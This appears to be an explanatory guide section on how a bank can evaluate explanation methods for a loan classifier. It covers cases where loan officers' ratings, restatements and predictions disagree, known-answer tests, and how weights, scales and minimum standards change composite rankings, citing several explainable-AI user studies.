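Before looking for a cause, the bank should check that the disagreement is real. A significant difference in ratings but not in predictions may only mean the study was too small. A study with 63 officers per group would miss a true prediction gain of 0.25 standard deviations about 70% of the time. The confidence interval around the estimated gain shows whether a useful benefit is still possible.

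### High ratings without better predictions

Officers may like an explanation that contains nothing useful for prediction, or they may have learned something the test didn't cover. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) tested how well people understood an algorithm and whether they could work out how to change its output. Its "Shapley" explanations were feature lists similar to the bank's Method A.

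| Explanation | Test of understanding | Test of how to change the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| Shapley feature list | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Description of a transparent algorithm | 1.36 | 1.36 |

People thought the feature lists would help them change the output, but they scored hardly better on that test than with no explanation. The lists did help them on the test of understanding. Anyone who tested only whether people could change an output would have wrongly concluded that they had learned nothing.

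Similar ratings can also hide a difference in performance. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. Two explanation methods got similar ratings for ease and understanding, but people's accuracy with them differed by about 20%.

To check whether the test is at fault, the bank can give a few officers an accurate written account of how the classifier works. If they can't predict its outputs either, the items are too hard. If they can, the bank can compare officers' ratings of the original explanation with their ratings of one that contains no information. Equal ratings would suggest that officers were responding to the explanation's form.

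### Low ratings despite better predictions

A useful explanation may be tiring to read, or it may make people aware of what they don't know. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared a chatbot that disclosed what an explanation covers with one that also supplied complementary information. Participants found the second more useful, though not significantly easier to understand. The paper suggests that disclosing an explanation's scope makes its gaps easier to notice.

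Officers may also mark down a faithful explanation because they consider the classifier unfair.

Separate questions about effort, missing information and the classifier's fairness would help distinguish these causes. The bank can also test a shorter explanation. If ratings rise and predictions stay as good, length was probably the problem. If officers dislike the explanation only when the classifier behaves oddly, the developers should check the classifier before changing the explanation. To check whether the officers' standards have shifted, the developers can ask them afterwards how well they think they understood the classifier at the start.

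### A correct restatement with poor predictions

An officer can repeat that missed payments matter most without knowing how many missed payments would reverse an output. She may also have memorised the sentence, forgotten it by the time of the test, or correctly restated an explanation that was wrong.

The developers can let some officers keep the explanation open during the prediction test. If this solves the problem, the officers had forgotten the explanation. If it doesn't, items that change one fact at a time will show whether officers can apply each part of the explanation alone. An officer who succeeds on those items but fails when several facts change probably can't combine the parts. Scoring her restatement against the classifier's behaviour, as well as the explanation's text, will show whether the explanation misled her.

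The opposite also happens, as in Baer and colleagues' study of line charts. Asking people to choose between several drawings of the pattern could show whether they had misunderstood it or only struggled to describe it.

### Good predictions with an explanation that fails the known-answer test

People may predict well without using the explanation, and comparing them with a group that gets no explanations would show this. They may also be using a leaked output. Or the explanation may name a wrong fact that usually occurs with the right one.

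Suppose the classifier declines applicants because of large debts, but the explanations cite missed payments. If the two facts point to the same output for 90% of applicants, an officer who relies on missed payments will get about 18 of 20 randomly chosen items right. On 20 items where the two facts point to different outputs, she will get none right. These items expose the mistake best, but an ordinary test will contain very few of them.

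The known-answer test may also be misleading. A method can fail on a planted rule but work on the real classifier, or the answer key may be wrong. The developers should therefore change the facts in real applications one at a time and compare the effects with the explanations. If the explanations are wrong for real applications too, good predictions don't justify keeping them. An officer relying on them would tell a declined applicant to catch up on missed payments when only paying off debt would help.

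Baer and colleagues cite work by Colin and colleagues that found no clear link between computed measures of an explanation's correctness and how well people predicted an image classifier's outputs. For some sets of images, people did worse with the more correct explanations. The explanation methods also differed in complexity, so correctness may not be why people did worse, but the results are a reason not to assume that one score can substitute for the other.

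### Combining the results in one score

A single score makes methods easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the measures. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, used a technique that keeps the spread of people's answers. They collected 147 responses to a questionnaire about six explanation styles for film recommendations. Participants rated each style from 1 to 5 on efficiency, effectiveness, persuasiveness, satisfaction, trust and transparency.

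For each quality, the method finds the share of people who chose each grade, from "very poor" to "very good". It then combines the shares:

overall share for a grade = sum over all qualities of (weight × share for that grade)

Zhong and Negre gave each of the six qualities a weight of 1/6. The grade with the largest overall share becomes the style's label. This table shows the results for two of the styles.

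| Style | Very poor | Poor | Medium | Good | Very good | Label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to films you have watched | 4% | 13% | 21% | 42% | 19% | Good | 3.53 |
| Suits your mood, health, location and the weather | 19% | 17% | 15% | 20% | 29% | Very good | 3.15 |

The second style got the best label of all six, although its average rating was the second lowest. Opinions of it were divided, and the largest group was enthusiastic. This division is visible in the full set of shares but not in the label. Zhong and Negre also describe a third style as "good", although its largest share was "medium" (33%, against 32% for "good").

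They chose this method partly because the qualities are correlated, which they consider a problem for a simple average. But equal weights don't solve that problem. Satisfaction and trust correlated at 0.82 for the explanations about mood and weather, so the score counts much the same opinion twice.

The composite also leaves out what people did. Participants considered the explanations about similar films the most efficient, but took six seconds to rate a film with them, compared with 4.8 seconds when they saw only its average rating. A bank that combined its officers' ratings in this way would have a more detailed summary of their opinions, but no evidence about their understanding.

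### Weights that reverse the ranking

In this new set of invented results, the bank combines a rating, a prediction test and a known-answer test, all scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correct predictions | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate in the known-answer test | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Composite with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | **0.715** | 0.690 |
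| Composite with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.665 | **0.715** |

Method A comes first if satisfaction counts for half the score, and B comes first if predictions do. If the bank splits the remaining weight equally between the other two measures, A comes first whenever satisfaction counts for more than 40%.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. Someone guessing between "approve" and "decline" will be right half the time, so the bank could reasonably count 50% correct as 0 and 100% as 1. The prediction scores then become 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B. With the first set of weights, B now scores slightly higher than A on the same answers, 0.615 to 0.610.

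Liao and colleagues suggest using their importance ratings to inform such weights. Using the ratings directly would make little difference. Faithfulness and ease of understanding scored 4.22 and 4.07 for decisions, which gives weights of 51% and 49%. For auditing, the weights would be 56% and 44%. The bank would have to decide how much to widen these differences.

### Minimum standards and profiles

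In a weighted average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Under the first set of weights, a method with satisfaction of 0.95, predictions no better than guessing and a hit rate of zero would still score 0.625 on the original scale. Setting a minimum standard for each measure prevents this.

It is hard to decide where to set a threshold for acceptable explanation quality. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, examined 15 surveys and found no threshold values. They note that a comparison can therefore show which of two methods is better, but not whether either is good enough. They recommend comparing methods by appropriate trust, meaning how well users distinguish right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly.

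The bank will have to set its own minimums, preferably before it sees the results. Suppose it requires a hit rate of at least 60%. Method A's 60% comes from 180 cases and has a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, so its true rate could easily be below the minimum. Method B's interval is about 63% to 77%. If the bank requires the whole interval to be above the minimum, only B passes.

A profile reports every measure separately, with its interval and the result for the group without explanations. It takes longer to read than a composite and doesn't choose a winner, but readers can apply their own priorities. An auditor could reject Method A because of its hit rate, while a branch manager could see that officers may need some persuading to read Method B. The bank can also set firm minimums for faithfulness and prediction, then use the full profiles to choose among the methods that pass. If it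 also publishes a composite, it should state the weights and scales and show how far they can change before the ranking changes.
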